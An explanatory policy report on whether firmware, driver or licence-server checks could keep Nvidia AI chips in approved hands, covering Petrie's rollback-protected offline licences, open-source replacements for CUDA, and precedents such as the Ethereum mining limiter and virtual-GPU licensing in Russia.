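Suppose a chip's ratchet is set to 10, and version 12 of its firmware is the first to contain a licence check. The owner could install version 12 and then go back to version 11. Once somebody raises the ratchet to 12, the chip won't load version 11, even though that version's signature is still valid. But an owner who never raises the ratchet can run version 11 indefinitely.

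Petrie proposes that the factory raise the ratchet on new chips before sale. For chips already sold, he would ask owners to raise it when they install the new firmware, and then confirm the change by attestation, in which the chip signs a report about its own state. He suggests that governments compel the update if they can. Otherwise, they could make it a condition of easy approval for future chip purchases, and the vendor could tie the warranty to it. A cloud company would probably comply. Someone who bought smuggled chips has no approval to lose and probably no warranty, so they would be foolish to install the update.

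A security fix doesn't stop owners from running older, flawed firmware unless the ratchet is also raised. If version 13 has a flaw that lets an owner skip the licence check, any chip with its ratchet at 13 or below can still run that version after version 14 fixes the flaw. Petrie therefore wants thorough testing before each release and a raised ratchet after each security fix. Signature checks have also sometimes failed, on hardware from Nvidia and other makers, and a ratchet doesn't help if a chip accepts firmware that its maker never signed.

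Petrie argues that the H100 already has what his design needs. He relies on Nvidia's product brief for one version of the chip, which lists code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation. Revoking a key also retires old firmware, because the chip then rejects anything signed with that key. But the brief describes these protections for the firmware in the GPU's ROM. GSP-RM comes from the host each time the driver starts it, and the kernel documentation for that step mentions signatures but no version check. The H100 may well check the version of GSP-RM too, but on the public evidence, Petrie's case is stronger for a licence check in the ROM firmware than for one in GSP-RM.

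### Petrie's offline licences

Rollback protection only blocks old firmware. Any version it still allows would run indefinitely, so an owner could stop updating after the last version they found acceptable. Petrie adds a kind of expiry date, using the offline licensing that CNAS described.

Each licence in Petrie's design is a small file that mainly contains the identity of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. A regulator signs the file with its private key. The matching public key is part of the firmware, so an owner cannot swap in a different key without breaking the vendor's signature on the firmware. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in a little under six days.

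When the chip starts, it checks its memory for a licence. The licence must name this chip, have a higher number than any licence already used, grant a sensible allowance, and carry the regulator's valid signature. If a licence passes, the chip records its number, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work. The meter counts down with each clock cycle, and at zero the chip stops and checks for another licence. Whenever no licence passes, the chip reports an error and does not compute. It never needs an internet connection, because the owner can email the regulator a list of chip identities and load the licences by hand.

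The record of used licences is a weak point. It has to survive a loss of power, so it needs non-volatile memory, and the owner must not be able to rewrite it. Ordinary flash memory won't do, because an owner could copy its contents before using a licence, then restore the copy and use the licence again. Signing the record doesn't prevent this, because the old copy also has a valid signature. Petrie prefers eFuses, tiny links that the chip can change once and never restore, but he guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them to spare.

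That shortage limits how tightly a regulator could control an owner's use of the chip. With 100 spare fuses and one fuse per licence, a chip with a five-year life could use a new licence about every 18 days. Restarts also use up licences, because the chip loses its remaining allowance when it powers off. The regulator would have to issue larger licences to make the fuses last, and an owner who had just loaded one could then keep computing for weeks after the regulator refused to issue more.

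Petrie offers an alternative for chips without suitable memory. At each start, the chip would generate a request containing a new random number, and the regulator would sign that request, so the owner could not reuse an old signature. This avoids the fuses but makes every restart depend on a reply from the regulator. Owners could also stockpile unused licences under the main design, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attested proof of use before issuing more.

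He rates two hardware features as highly important: firmware verification with rollback protection, and memory that an attacker cannot easily modify (which the random request could replace). He rates attestation, several independent meters and tamper-proofing as of medium importance. Without access to the chips' internal design, he estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six. Existing chips could then get the system within a year.

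Most of the easy ways to evade licensing fail on a chip that leaves the factory with this firmware and a raised ratchet. A saved copy of the firmware works only while the owner has licences, and the signature check blocks both edited firmware and a homemade replacement. The owner would have to deceive the regulator, attack the hardware or buy a different chip. On an H100 smuggled before any of this existed, evading licensing with a saved copy still takes almost no effort. Proposed laws that would require licensing firmware would therefore be harder to evade on new chips than on old ones.

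Petrie concedes that his firmware design is vulnerable to physical attack, such as tampering with the signals that feed the meter. He would have the chip compare several meters and discard its remaining allowance if they disagreed, but he doesn't claim that this would stop a determined attacker. His main argument is that such attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. A software crack can be copied with almost no effort, whereas an attacker with a soldering iron or a laser has to start again on each chip. For the same reason, the private keys are the most dangerous thing to lose. A thief could use the regulator's key to issue licences for every chip, or the vendor's key to sign firmware that contained no check. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence.

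Petrie's later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), takes physical attacks more seriously. It warns that sophisticated attackers could target single points of failure in a firmware design, and proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip instead. Each circuit would start with no allowance at power-on, send its own random request, and block an essential part of the chip's work, such as routing data, until it received a valid licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of a chip the size of the H100. Firmware updates cannot add these circuits, so the chips already in use, including every diverted one, would never have them.

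## Replacing CUDA on Nvidia's own chips

Since the holder of a diverted chip can refuse new firmware, Nvidia might put a rule in the driver or the CUDA libraries instead. Holders have more reason to update those, because new AI models need new versions. A holder who wants to keep the chips but escape the rule could try to replace Nvidia's software above the firmware. Programmers have written substitutes for every layer from the kernel-mode driver up to the matrix routines, but they have tested them mostly on gaming cards, and in the few published results the substitutes run far slower than CUDA.

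### The kernel modules Nvidia publishes

Nvidia did part of the work itself in May 2022, when it began publishing the source code of its Linux kernel modules, including nvidia.ko, under licences that let anyone change and redistribute the code. At release, Nvidia called the modules production-ready for Turing and Ampere data-centre chips, but support for gaming and workstation cards was still at an early stage. In *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*, Nvidia's Armstrong (2024) wrote that applications ran at least as fast on the open modules as on the closed ones. He gave no benchmark figures, but the claim is easy to believe because both versions come from the same underlying code.

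An owner who edits the modules can keep the rest of CUDA. According to Nvidia's installation notes, the closed parts of the driver are the same with either version of the modules, and users can install those parts alone and build the modules from source. The source and the closed parts must come from the same release, so the owner has to redo the edit for each new release they install, or make it only once if they stay on a saved copy.

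Owners of gaming cards have already removed a limit this way. When several GPUs run one model together, they constantly exchange intermediate results, which is fastest when they read and write each other's memory directly. Nvidia's driver blocks direct transfer on its top gaming cards, so the data has to pass through the host's memory. *Patching NVIDIA's driver and vLLM to enable P2P on consumer GPUs* (2026) found that the hardware is capable of direct transfer and attributes the block to Nvidia's wish to sell more professional cards. A community version of the open modules removes the block.

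The gain in speed may be small. *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2* reports an average improvement of 2.7 per cent from direct transfer over the ordinary route in a test on two RTX 5090 cards. Each setting was timed only once, so some of that could be noise. But Nvidia's own communication library did switch to direct transfer, and the closed libraries and signed firmware kept working with the edited module. A location check in nvidia.ko would be just as open to editing.

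The published modules contain only part of the driver, because Nvidia has moved much of the driver's old work into GSP-RM. threedots.ovh, a technical blog, compared the main precompiled component of each version and found that it was 44 megabytes in the closed driver and 6.3 megabytes in the open one. Some of the difference is firmware that the closed file includes for running chips without the GSP.

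### Reaching the driver without the CUDA library

A program can use an Nvidia GPU without the closed-source libcuda library if it sends the right requests directly to Nvidia's kernel driver, nvidia.ko. Google's gVisor project, which isolates programs from the operating system, describes these requests in a design note on giving isolated programs access to Nvidia GPUs.

The open-source AI framework tinygrad, led by George Hotz and maintained by his company, tiny corp, can run on Nvidia chips with or without Nvidia's CUDA library. Its CUDA backend calls the library, while its NV backend skips it and communicates directly with the driver, according to *Misc 2*, part of Adventures with TinyGrad, a programmer's study notes on the code.

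The same programmer tried the opening steps by hand on an RTX 3080 laptop chip in *Misc 3*, from Adventures with TinyGrad. The program first opens the driver's control file and requests a "root client", an object to which the driver attaches everything else it creates for that program. It then sets up memory management, gets a list of the GPUs present and creates objects for the one it will use. Finally, it maps 64 kilobytes of the chip's registers into its own memory, so that it can signal the chip without going through the driver each time.

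These requests worked even though the programmer admits not knowing what some of the numbers in Nvidia's names mean. The notes are unfinished, and their steps for allocating memory and launching a kernel still call the CUDA library. The kernel was also compiled with nvcc, Nvidia's compiler. tinygrad's NV backend handles memory and launches kernels without the CUDA library.

*LibreCUDA* is a separate open project to replace the interface that libcuda offers to programs. It makes the same kind of requests to Nvidia's kernel modules and writes the job descriptions and commands that the chip reads. It loads GPU kernels already compiled for CUDA, so an owner would still need Nvidia's compiler or a collection of compiled kernels.

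On Linux, both projects run on top of nvidia.ko. Current Macs have no Nvidia driver, so tiny corp also had to write its own. Tom's Hardware's *Apple MacBook successfully runs an Nvidia GPU through USB4* reported in October 2025 that tiny corp had the RTX 30, 40 and 50 series working with MacBooks. Its driver works only on chips that have a GSP, because it too relies on Nvidia's firmware to manage the chip.

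The Mac driver also works only with tinygrad, according to heise's *First eGPU drivers for Apple Silicon Macs*. An owner whose models run in PyTorch would have to port them to tinygrad, whereas existing CUDA programs run unchanged if the owner edits nvidia.ko or replaces it with something like nvdriver.

### Compilers that write Nvidia's machine code

A replacement for nvcc and ptxas has to produce SASS, including timing information that Nvidia doesn't document. The best-known open compiler that does this is NAK, which is part of Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers. NAK is used by NVK, Mesa's driver for the Vulkan graphics interface on Nvidia chips.

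Ekstrand submitted the first public draft of the NAK compiler in *nouveau,nvk* after about six months' work. Compute shaders, the Vulkan equivalent of CUDA kernels, worked on Turing chips and passed most of the relevant conformance tests. She described everything else as "a bit sketchy still". Phoronix's *Rust-Written NAK Compiler Merged For Nouveau/NVK In Mesa 24.0* reported that the finished merge contained 425 commits, or recorded sets of changes, and that Mesa now used NAK by default on Turing and newer cards.

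The developers had little documentation to work from, and most of it consists of header files that Nvidia has published, according to Mesa's notes on NVK. Even so, by June 2026 Mesa listed NVK as conforming to Vulkan 1.4 on every chip it officially supports, including the RTX 50 series. The conformance tests check whether a driver gives correct results but don't measure its speed.

tinygrad can use NAK in place of Nvidia's compiler. It translates its kernels into NIR, the intermediate code that Mesa's compilers share, and NAK turns that into SASS. This option has been in tinygrad's releases since version 0.12, which came out on 12 January 2026, according to LinuxBot (2026).

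tiny corp had already combined NAK with its Mac driver in the October 2025 instructions that Tom's Hardware reproduced. Anyone who followed them was running an Nvidia chip without any Nvidia software above the firmware. The test program that tiny corp suggested performed an addition. By July 2026, however, the setup instructions in tinygrad's *TinyGPU* had owners of Nvidia cards install nvcc, packaged so that it could run on a Mac.

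Better-funded teams also keep Nvidia's compiler. The company Modular has its own programming language, Mojo, and its own software for running AI models, MAX, but both rely on Nvidia's PTX compiler library for the last step to SASS. According to Modular's *Support for older NVIDIA GPUs and drivers in Mojo and MAX*, moving to the CUDA 13 version of this library added support for new chips but stopped Mojo and MAX from working on chips older than Turing or with drivers older than version 580. Modular responded by letting users substitute an older copy of ptxas that they had installed themselves.

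An owner outside the rules could do the same with a saved copy of ptxas, and would need a tool like NAK only for chips that the copy doesn't support.

| Software | What it replaces | What it still takes from Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Edited open modules | Parts of nvidia.ko | Firmware, libcuda, compiler, libraries |
| LibreCUDA | libcuda | Firmware, nvidia.ko, compiler |
| tinygrad's NV backend on Linux | libcuda, runtime, libraries | Firmware, nvidia.ko, and the compiler unless the owner chooses NAK |
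| tinygrad on a Mac | The same, plus nvidia.ko | Firmware, and the compiler in the usual setup |
| NVK with NAK | User-mode driver, compiler | Firmware, which Nouveau loads |

### How fast the open software runs

Very few people have measured these substitutes against CUDA. The most direct comparison, from February 2026, ran the small language model Qwen 2.5 1.5B on an RTX 5090. According to Wizwand's *LLM Inference on Qwen 1.5B Instruct 2.5*, a page of collected benchmark results, PyTorch generated 155.3 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second with CUDA and 17.9 with torch-webgpu, about 12 per cent as many. An Apple M2, a much weaker chip for laptops and small desktops, generated 20.6.

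torch-webgpu isn't one of the projects described above. It sends PyTorch's work through WebGPU, an interface designed for web browsers, and it can run on top of Nvidia's own graphics driver. The test therefore shows how much speed an owner can lose by giving up CUDA's libraries and launch software, even with Nvidia's driver still in place. The CUDA figure wasn't the card's best either, because PyTorch ran in "eager" mode, which sends operations to the chip one at a time.

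The best independent figure for tinygrad comes from Alex Ziskind, a YouTuber who connected an RTX 5090 to a Mac Mini in April 2026. The RTX 5090 generated 7.48 tokens a second running Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. There was no CUDA result for comparison because CUDA doesn't run on current Macs. TechSpot reports that llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, was about ten times faster on the Mac's own graphics chip.

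In Ziskind's test, the RTX 5090 read its memory at only 33 gigabytes a second, less than 2 per cent of the 1.8 terabytes a second it can reach. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia RTX 5090 runs on macOS with new custom driver* attributes the slowness to the kernels that tinygrad generates, not to the cable between the Mac and the card. The setup used Nvidia's compiler, so the compiler's last step is unlikely to be the main cause.

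Memory speed matters so much because the chip has to read nearly all of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, for each token it generates. At 33 gigabytes a second and 7.48 tokens a second, the chip read about 4.4 gigabytes per token. This is roughly the size of Llama 3.1 8B with its weights compressed to four bits each, so the two measurements are consistent.

When processing the user's prompt, though, the chip can handle many tokens at once and use each weight many times after fetching it. That probably explains why Ziskind's card began its answers three to four times sooner than the Mac's own chip, even though it then generated them much more slowly.

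tiny corp has claimed far better results. heise reported in April that the company's software could supposedly use up to 80 per cent of the memory bandwidth on most cards. On an RTX 5090 running the same compressed model, that would allow about 330 tokens a second, more than forty times what Ziskind measured. The gap may narrow with tuning. tinygrad can try out different versions of a kernel, time them and keep the fastest, and Ziskind may not have used this feature. Until someone outside the company repeats the result, though, the 80 per cent is only a claim.

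Nobody appears to have published a comparison of tinygrad's NV backend, LibreCUDA or NAK with CUDA on a data-centre chip such as the A100, H100 or B200. In June 2026, tinygrad's *Runtimes* still listed the NV backend only for Ampere and Ada chips. That would cover the A100 but not the H100, although the list was evidently out of date, since Ziskind's card was a Blackwell. Results from gaming cards are a poor guide to the H100, because those cards lack its fastest matrix instructions, which a CUDA replacement would have to use well.

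### From one kernel to a training cluster

Getting a chip to produce correct results takes much less work than getting it to produce them quickly. A new chip has to support only about 25 low-level operations to run tinygrad, according to *tinygrad*, the main page of tiny corp's project. Those operations are enough to express a neural network, but its speed depends on how the compiler arranges them.

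Multiplying two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, an example from the same page, requires 1,024³, or about 1.07 billion, multiplications. The two matrices together contain only 2.1 million numbers, but a simple kernel that fetches both numbers from memory for every multiplication makes 2.1 billion reads, so the chip would spend nearly all its time waiting for data.

A tuned kernel divides the result into square tiles and keeps the numbers for each tile close to the processing units while it works on them. With tiles T numbers wide, the total number of reads for N × N matrices falls to:

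**reads = 2N³ / T**

Using tiles 128 wide cuts the number of reads from 2.1 billion to about 17 million. But the tiles have to fit into the chip's small fast memories, and their best size depends on the chip, the number format and the shape of the matrices. The programmer has to choose an order for the tiles that keeps useful data in the cache, arrange the numbers so that threads don't have to wait for the same part of memory, and fetch the next tile while the chip works on the current one. Nvidia's engineers have spent years making these choices for cuBLAS.

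Attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others, needs its own tuned kernels. For a text of 8,192 tokens, a straightforward kernel would write out a table of 67 million scores, then read it back, repeating this many times in every layer. Tuned kernels work through the table in tiles without storing all of it. Training also needs kernels for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight. None of the speed tests above included a backward-pass kernel.

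The strongest evidence that outsiders can match Nvidia's kernels comes from the cloud company CloudRift. Its *Outperforming vLLM and Llama.cpp on Gemma4-12B* describes a compiler that works out tile sizes and memory layouts automatically. CloudRift claims that the compiler's kernels are competitive with hand-tuned libraries "on the specific shapes and hardware", which here means one model on the RTX 5090 and 4090. The company is assessing its own product, but if it is right, tinygrad wasn't so slow in Ziskind's test because of a general lack of skill outside Nvidia, and an owner who needs to run only a few models could tune for just those.

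Training on thousands of chips brings problems that fast kernels don't solve. After each step, the chips have to combine their proposed changes to the model, usually through NCCL. In one common method, they form a ring and pass pieces of the data around it. If there are n chips and each holds S bytes of changes, each chip has to send:

**data sent per chip = 2S(n − 1) / n**

For a model with 8 billion weights and two bytes per change, the changes total 16 gigabytes, and with many chips each one sends almost 32 gigabytes per step. That takes about 0.64 seconds at 50 gigabytes a second, and about 1.3 seconds at half that speed. The chips sit idle during that time unless the software overlaps the transfers with calculation. NCCL also depends on the driver for its fastest routes. *Why bother with NCCL P2P?* (2025) explains that NCCL uses direct transfers between GPUs where possible and falls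 back on slower ones when the driver blocks them.

Nvidia wrote NCCL to run on CUDA, so a team that had replaced libcuda would have to port NCCL or write another library, then tune the result for its own network. None of the projects described above replaces Fabric Manager, which sets up the NVLink switches inside each server. The team could keep a saved copy of Fabric Manager, but it would have to work with whatever driver the team now used.

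Hardware failures are also frequent in large clusters. If each chip broke down once in five years, a cluster of 10,000 would lose one about every four and a half hours. The cluster's software has to detect the failure, find the faulty machine, bring in a spare and restart from the last saved state. Nvidia's driver reports many of the error codes that operators use for this. With a new driver and compiler, operators would also have to work out whether the hardware or their own software was at fault. A compiler bug that made some results slightly wrong would be worse than a crash, because training could continue for days before anyone noticed.

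### The cost of an independent stack

NAK is the clearest indication of how much work it takes to replace one layer of Nvidia's software. A small project led by Ekstrand, an experienced developer, produced a usable compiler for Nvidia's chips in about half a year with little documentation. But Ekstrand already knew Mesa well and could build on its shared compiler code. The project also aimed for correct graphics and general computation, not the matrix speeds that AI companies need.

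tinygrad covers far more of the stack and has taken much longer. By August 2026 its code history contained 14,239 commits, and tiny corp was also paying cash bounties to outsiders for certain improvements. The company supports several makers' chips, so only part of that effort went into Nvidia's. Even after all this work, tinygrad's one independent result on an RTX 5090 was slower than a Mac's own graphics chip. No public project has combined an independent compiler, tuned kernels and cluster software on Nvidia's data-centre chips, so nobody knows what the whole job would cost.

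An owner of 10,000 chips can easily afford programmers to replace CUDA, so the leverage comes mainly from the speed they fail to recover. Suppose, using invented figures, that the owner pays 50 engineers $300,000 a year each for two years. That is $30 million, or $3,000 per chip. If each chip does $50,000 worth of work over its life, losing 6 per cent of its speed costs as much as the engineers. At 12 per cent of CUDA's speed, as in the torch-webgpu test, the owner would lose $44,000 per chip.

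Even very slow software could be worth using for someone whose only other choice was to switch the chips off. At 12 per cent of CUDA's speed, each chip in this example would still do $6,000 worth of work. Paying the engineers would leave $3,000 per chip for electricity and buildings, which is unlikely to be enough. At half of CUDA's speed, $22,000 per chip would be left, and running the chips could easily be profitable.

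### Replacing only the layer with the rule

Most owners would need to change or replace only the part of the stack that enforces the rule. If Nvidia put a location check in nvidia.ko, owners could edit the published source without losing speed. If the check were in libcuda, they could change the binary or use a runtime like LibreCUDA, once one was complete enough for their programs. If it were in cuBLAS, substitute kernels may be slower, but owners could avoid the check by using an older copy of the library until they needed support for a new chip.

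None of this helps against a rule in the firmware. Even the Nova driver needs Nvidia's signed Booter to load code onto the GSP, as Nvidia engineer Courbot notes in a letter introducing code for the driver.

A firmware rule can't easily depend on what an owner is computing, because programs send their kernels to the chip without passing each one through GSP-RM. But a licence check like Petrie's would stop tinygrad on a Mac just as it would stop CUDA in a data centre, unless the owner had older firmware that the chip still accepted.

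## Limits enforced by the driver and the licence server

Nvidia has used its software to limit what buyers could do with chips they owned, though for commercial reasons. In 2021 it halved the speed at which some gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and within fifteen months miners could get full speed from most of them. Nvidia also sells licences for sharing one GPU among several users. If a licence is missing, the driver first slows CUDA and then shuts it off. In 2022 Nvidia stopped renewing those licences in Russia, and cloud gaming companies there reportedly lost much of their capacity. Both limits depended on the driver, but miners had to bypass theirs only once, while the Russian companies needed Nvidia to renew their licences.

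### The mining limiter

Until September 2022, people could earn Ethereum's currency by mining, in which computers race to find a number that passes a mathematical test. Each guess requires a calculation called a hash, so faster hardware makes more guesses. GPUs compute these hashes quickly, and by early 2021 miners were buying so many gaming cards that gamers struggled to find any.

Nvidia's February 2021 blog post *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced a limit on the new RTX 3060. The card's driver would detect specific features of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the mining rate by about half. The same post introduced a separate line of processors for professional miners, without display outputs, so the limit also steered miners towards another Nvidia product. ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* noted that the limit did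 not cover every cryptocurrency.

If the limit had existed only in the driver, miners could have escaped it by installing a different driver. Nvidia spokesman Brian Del Rizzo said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS (firmware stored on the card) prevented anyone from removing the limit. Nvidia did not publish the details. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explained that the protection relied on signature checks on the BIOS and the driver. A miner who edited the limit out of the driver would therefore break Nvidia's signature.

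Miners also could not avoid the limit by installing an older driver. The RTX 3060 was a new card, and Smith told a reader that every earlier driver for it had contained the limit, so miners had no saved copy without it.

In March 2021, less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia released a driver that lacked part of the card's limiter on Ethereum mining. The driver, version 470.05, was for software developers and members of Microsoft's test programme for Windows. According to Notebookcheck, it raised the card's mining speed from 25 million hashes a second to between 45 and 50 million. Nvidia said that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* found that many other websites already had copies.

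The signature check had worked, since the card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. The driver had no expiry date, and Smith concluded that miners on Windows should be able to use it indefinitely. It did less damage than it might have, because it was only for Windows and large mining operations preferred Linux. Some of the limiter's other checks also still worked, including one on the width of the card's connection to the host.

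Nvidia's repair applied only to new cards. From mid-May 2021 it shipped RTX 3060s that needed driver 466.27 or later and would not run with the faulty driver, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*. Despite its lower number, 466.27 was newer than the faulty driver. The new requirement had the same effect as the ratchet in Petrie's design. But cards from the first eleven weeks or so could still run the faulty driver, and their owners had no reason to stop using it.

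The same month, Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* announced that Nvidia would extend the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it would label "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Nvidia said the limit did not apply to cards people had already bought, according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti*. Those models had been on sale since 2020 with drivers that had no limit, so Nvidia could have slowed the older cards only if their owners had agreed to install worse software.

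### How miners got the speed back

Mining software recovered the lost speed in stages. NiceHash, which makes such software, announced in August 2021 that its software could reach 70 per cent of full speed on LHR cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* describes a rival program that reached about the same level and another that used the remaining 30 per cent to mine a second cryptocurrency.

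According to The Cryptonomist, NiceHash announced on 7 May 2022 that it had restored full speed. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports an independent test in which an RTX 3080 Ti reached 117 million hashes a second, compared with 85–88 million with earlier software. The earlier software had therefore reached about three-quarters of the card's full speed.

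The RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080 had a revised limiter that took a little longer to get around. NiceHash soon recovered 90 per cent of the mining speed on those cards too, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. That release of its software required a recent Nvidia driver, so miners could use it without giving up Nvidia's updates.

In early 2022, attackers stole about a terabyte of data from Nvidia. TechPowerUp reported that the attackers threatened to release driver code, firmware and a way around the limiter. It isn't clear that the theft helped NiceHash, which had reached 70 per cent months earlier. But it shows a risk for any limit that depends on the vendor keeping secrets, since one theft can affect every card.

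Nvidia appears to have dropped the limit later that year. TechPowerUp reported that driver 522.25 no longer included it and that the release notes didn't mention the change. The report was based on one owner's test of an RTX 3080 Ti. By then Ethereum had stopped using mining, so the limit no longer served its purpose.

Miners had a strong financial reason to want the limit removed. Smith estimated the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at around $5 a day. If the limit halved that, the owner of 1,000 cards would lose $2,500 a day, or more than $900,000 a year.

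The limiter was also harder to design than a location check would have been, because it had to distinguish Ethereum mining from the games and other programs that people run on a gaming card. Anyone writing mining software could change a program and time it on their own card to see whether the change avoided the limit. A rule that allowed an AI chip to run trained models but slowed training would have a similar problem, because running and training models both consist largely of matrix multiplications.

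Still, a miner who bought an LHR card in mid-May 2021 got only about half its full mining speed for roughly three months and about three-quarters for another nine. That year's delay was useful to Nvidia, which wanted to make the cards less attractive to miners during a shortage. A government might also value a year's delay in the use of smuggled AI chips, but a limit that fails after a year does little about a chip that its holder can use for five years.

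### Leasing permission to use a shared GPU

Data centres often run several virtual machines on one server, each behaving like a separate computer with its own operating system. Nvidia's virtual-GPU software, formerly called Grid, lets several virtual machines share one physical GPU. An office can use it to give employees remote desktops, and a cloud gaming company to serve several players from one card.

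The customer buys a pool of licences for this software, and a licence server, either hosted by Nvidia or run in the customer's own data centre, issues them. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for version 16 of the software describes how a virtual machine gets a licence. An administrator installs Nvidia's driver on each virtual machine and adds a configuration file from the licensing system. When the virtual machine starts, it leases a licence from the server over the network, and when it shuts down, it returns the licence to the pool. A company with 100 licences can therefore own more than 100 virtual machines, as long as no more than 100 need a licence at once.

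A virtual machine that fails to get a licence starts normally and gets worse over time:

| Time since start without a licence | Graphics | CUDA programs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Full capability | Full capability |
| After 20 minutes | At most 15 frames a second | Run more slowly |
| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames a second | Stop working |

After 24 hours the software also limits the GPU resources available to a virtual machine, so some programs fail to start or don't display properly. The delays presumably protect honest customers, who might otherwise lose a day's work over a network fault. Petrie's firmware design is much stricter, since a chip without a valid licence would not compute at all.

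The last column matters most for AI. Nvidia has already built and sold a driver that turns CUDA off when a licence is missing, so a licence check for AI chips wouldn't require a new invention. The scheme is still in use, and Nvidia's documentation, updated in November 2026, includes a client licensing guide.

But Nvidia uses software enforcement for only some of these products:

| Use of the GPU | How Nvidia enforces the licence |
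|---|---|
| Shared GPU for virtual workstations or office desktops | Software |
| Shared GPU for streaming single applications to many users | Software for one user, contract for the others |
| Whole GPU for professional 3D graphics | Software |
| Whole GPU for ordinary PC applications | Contract |
| GPU shared through Microsoft RemoteFX or VMware vSGA | Contract |

Where only the contract applies, the customer is responsible for buying enough licences, and the virtual machine never contacts a licence server. Nvidia's status command shows such a product as licensed whether or not anyone has paid. A customer whose uses all fall into this group doesn't need a licence server.

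Companies that train large AI models usually run CUDA directly on whole GPUs, using Nvidia's ordinary data-centre driver, which doesn't require a licence. The schedule above therefore doesn't affect the typical holder of diverted chips.

### A limit that exists only in the contract

Nvidia has also used contract terms to restrict AI work itself. Morris (2018), in *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers*, reported that the company had changed the terms for its consumer cards, GeForce and Titan. *Nvidia's change of licensing terms*, a discussion among users of a machine translation program, quotes the new clause, under which the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". The clause made an exception for blockchain processing, which includes cryptocurrency mining, although three years later Nvidia was trying to keep miners away from the same range of cards.

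According to Morris, a high-end GeForce card cost $700 or more, while a V100, then Nvidia's data-centre GPU, cost nearly $10,000. The cheaper card was good enough for some AI work, so the clause protected a very profitable business. Nvidia's stated reason for the clause was that consumer cards weren't designed for the heat and constant load of a data centre. The company also said that most academic projects were too small to count as data centres and that it would "work with" people who used the cards outside the licence. One person in the translation discussion also thought that most of the group were too small for the clause to affect them.

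The clause restricts only the software, and it had force because companies depended on Nvidia's driver. A company that bought a GeForce card owned it outright and could put it wherever it liked, but the card was of little use for AI without the driver, and using the driver meant accepting the clause. In principle the company could have avoided Nvidia's terms by using Nouveau instead, but its recent cards would then have run only at low clock speeds.

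Nvidia can enforce such a clause only if it finds out about the breach and is willing to sue or stop supplying the customer. Either step would hurt a large cloud company, which has assets in countries with working courts and wants to buy Nvidia's next chips. Someone who bought smuggled chips already risks punishment for breaking export law, and breaching a software contract adds almost nothing to that risk.

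### Russia in 2022

Andreikovets, in *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies*, relayed a report by the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Nvidia had stopped selling and renewing Grid licences in Russia. As a result, a server with two Nvidia cards could now serve only two players at once, down from eight, and cloud gaming prices had started to rise. Tech Beastz's *Sberbank and Yandex may start having problems.Nvidia's reason* (2022), which summarises the same report, shows that Kommersant had spoken to the founder of Loudplay, a Russian cloud gaming provider.

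With two players on two cards, the provider seems to have gone back to giving each player a whole card. The cards still worked, but the provider now needed four servers to support as many players as one had before, at a time when Nvidia had also stopped selling hardware to Russia. The figures cover only one type of server. Neither summary covers what happened to the companies afterwards, so it isn't clear how long the loss lasted or whether some of them found a way around the licence check.

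Both summaries also mention possible trouble for supercomputers belonging to the bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex. That trouble seems less likely to have been serious, because neither summary describes a supercomputer that stopped or slowed down, and a machine that runs large calculations on whole GPUs has little need to divide them among virtual machines.

Nvidia only had to let a customer's licence run out, and the software already installed in Russia reduced what the customer could do. This didn't require Nvidia to send an update or connect to any server there. Blocking driver downloads has a weaker effect, because anyone with a copy of the driver can pass it on.

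The effect depended on the licences having an end date. A local licence server doesn't stop just because Nvidia withdraws support. When Nvidia ended support for its older licence-server software in July 2023, the copies already in customers' data centres continued to work in read-only mode. A customer with such a server and a licence that never expired would have had much less to fear from a refusal to renew.

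The refusal also gave Nvidia little leverage in the sense used here, because the Russian companies had no rule they could obey to get their licences back. If a government wanted to use licences to keep AI chips in approved places, it would need to give honest owners a dependable way to renew those licences.

### Where each check ran

Nvidia's mining limiter was better protected by design than its virtual-GPU slowdown. The limiter was tied to signature checks on the driver and the card's firmware, while the virtual-GPU guide describes a slowdown that the driver applies inside the customer's own virtual machine. Yet the limiter eventually stopped reducing miners' capacity, while the virtual-GPU slowdown cut the capacity of at least one Russian server by three-quarters.

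The difference came partly from what the owner still needed from the vendor after the sale. An RTX 3060 could mine using only the card and its host computer, so once NiceHash had working software, Nvidia had nothing left to withhold. A virtual machine, however, has to obtain a licence lease when it starts, and the pool of leases shrinks when the customer's licences expire. Keeping an old driver doesn't avoid this, because the old driver needs a licence too.

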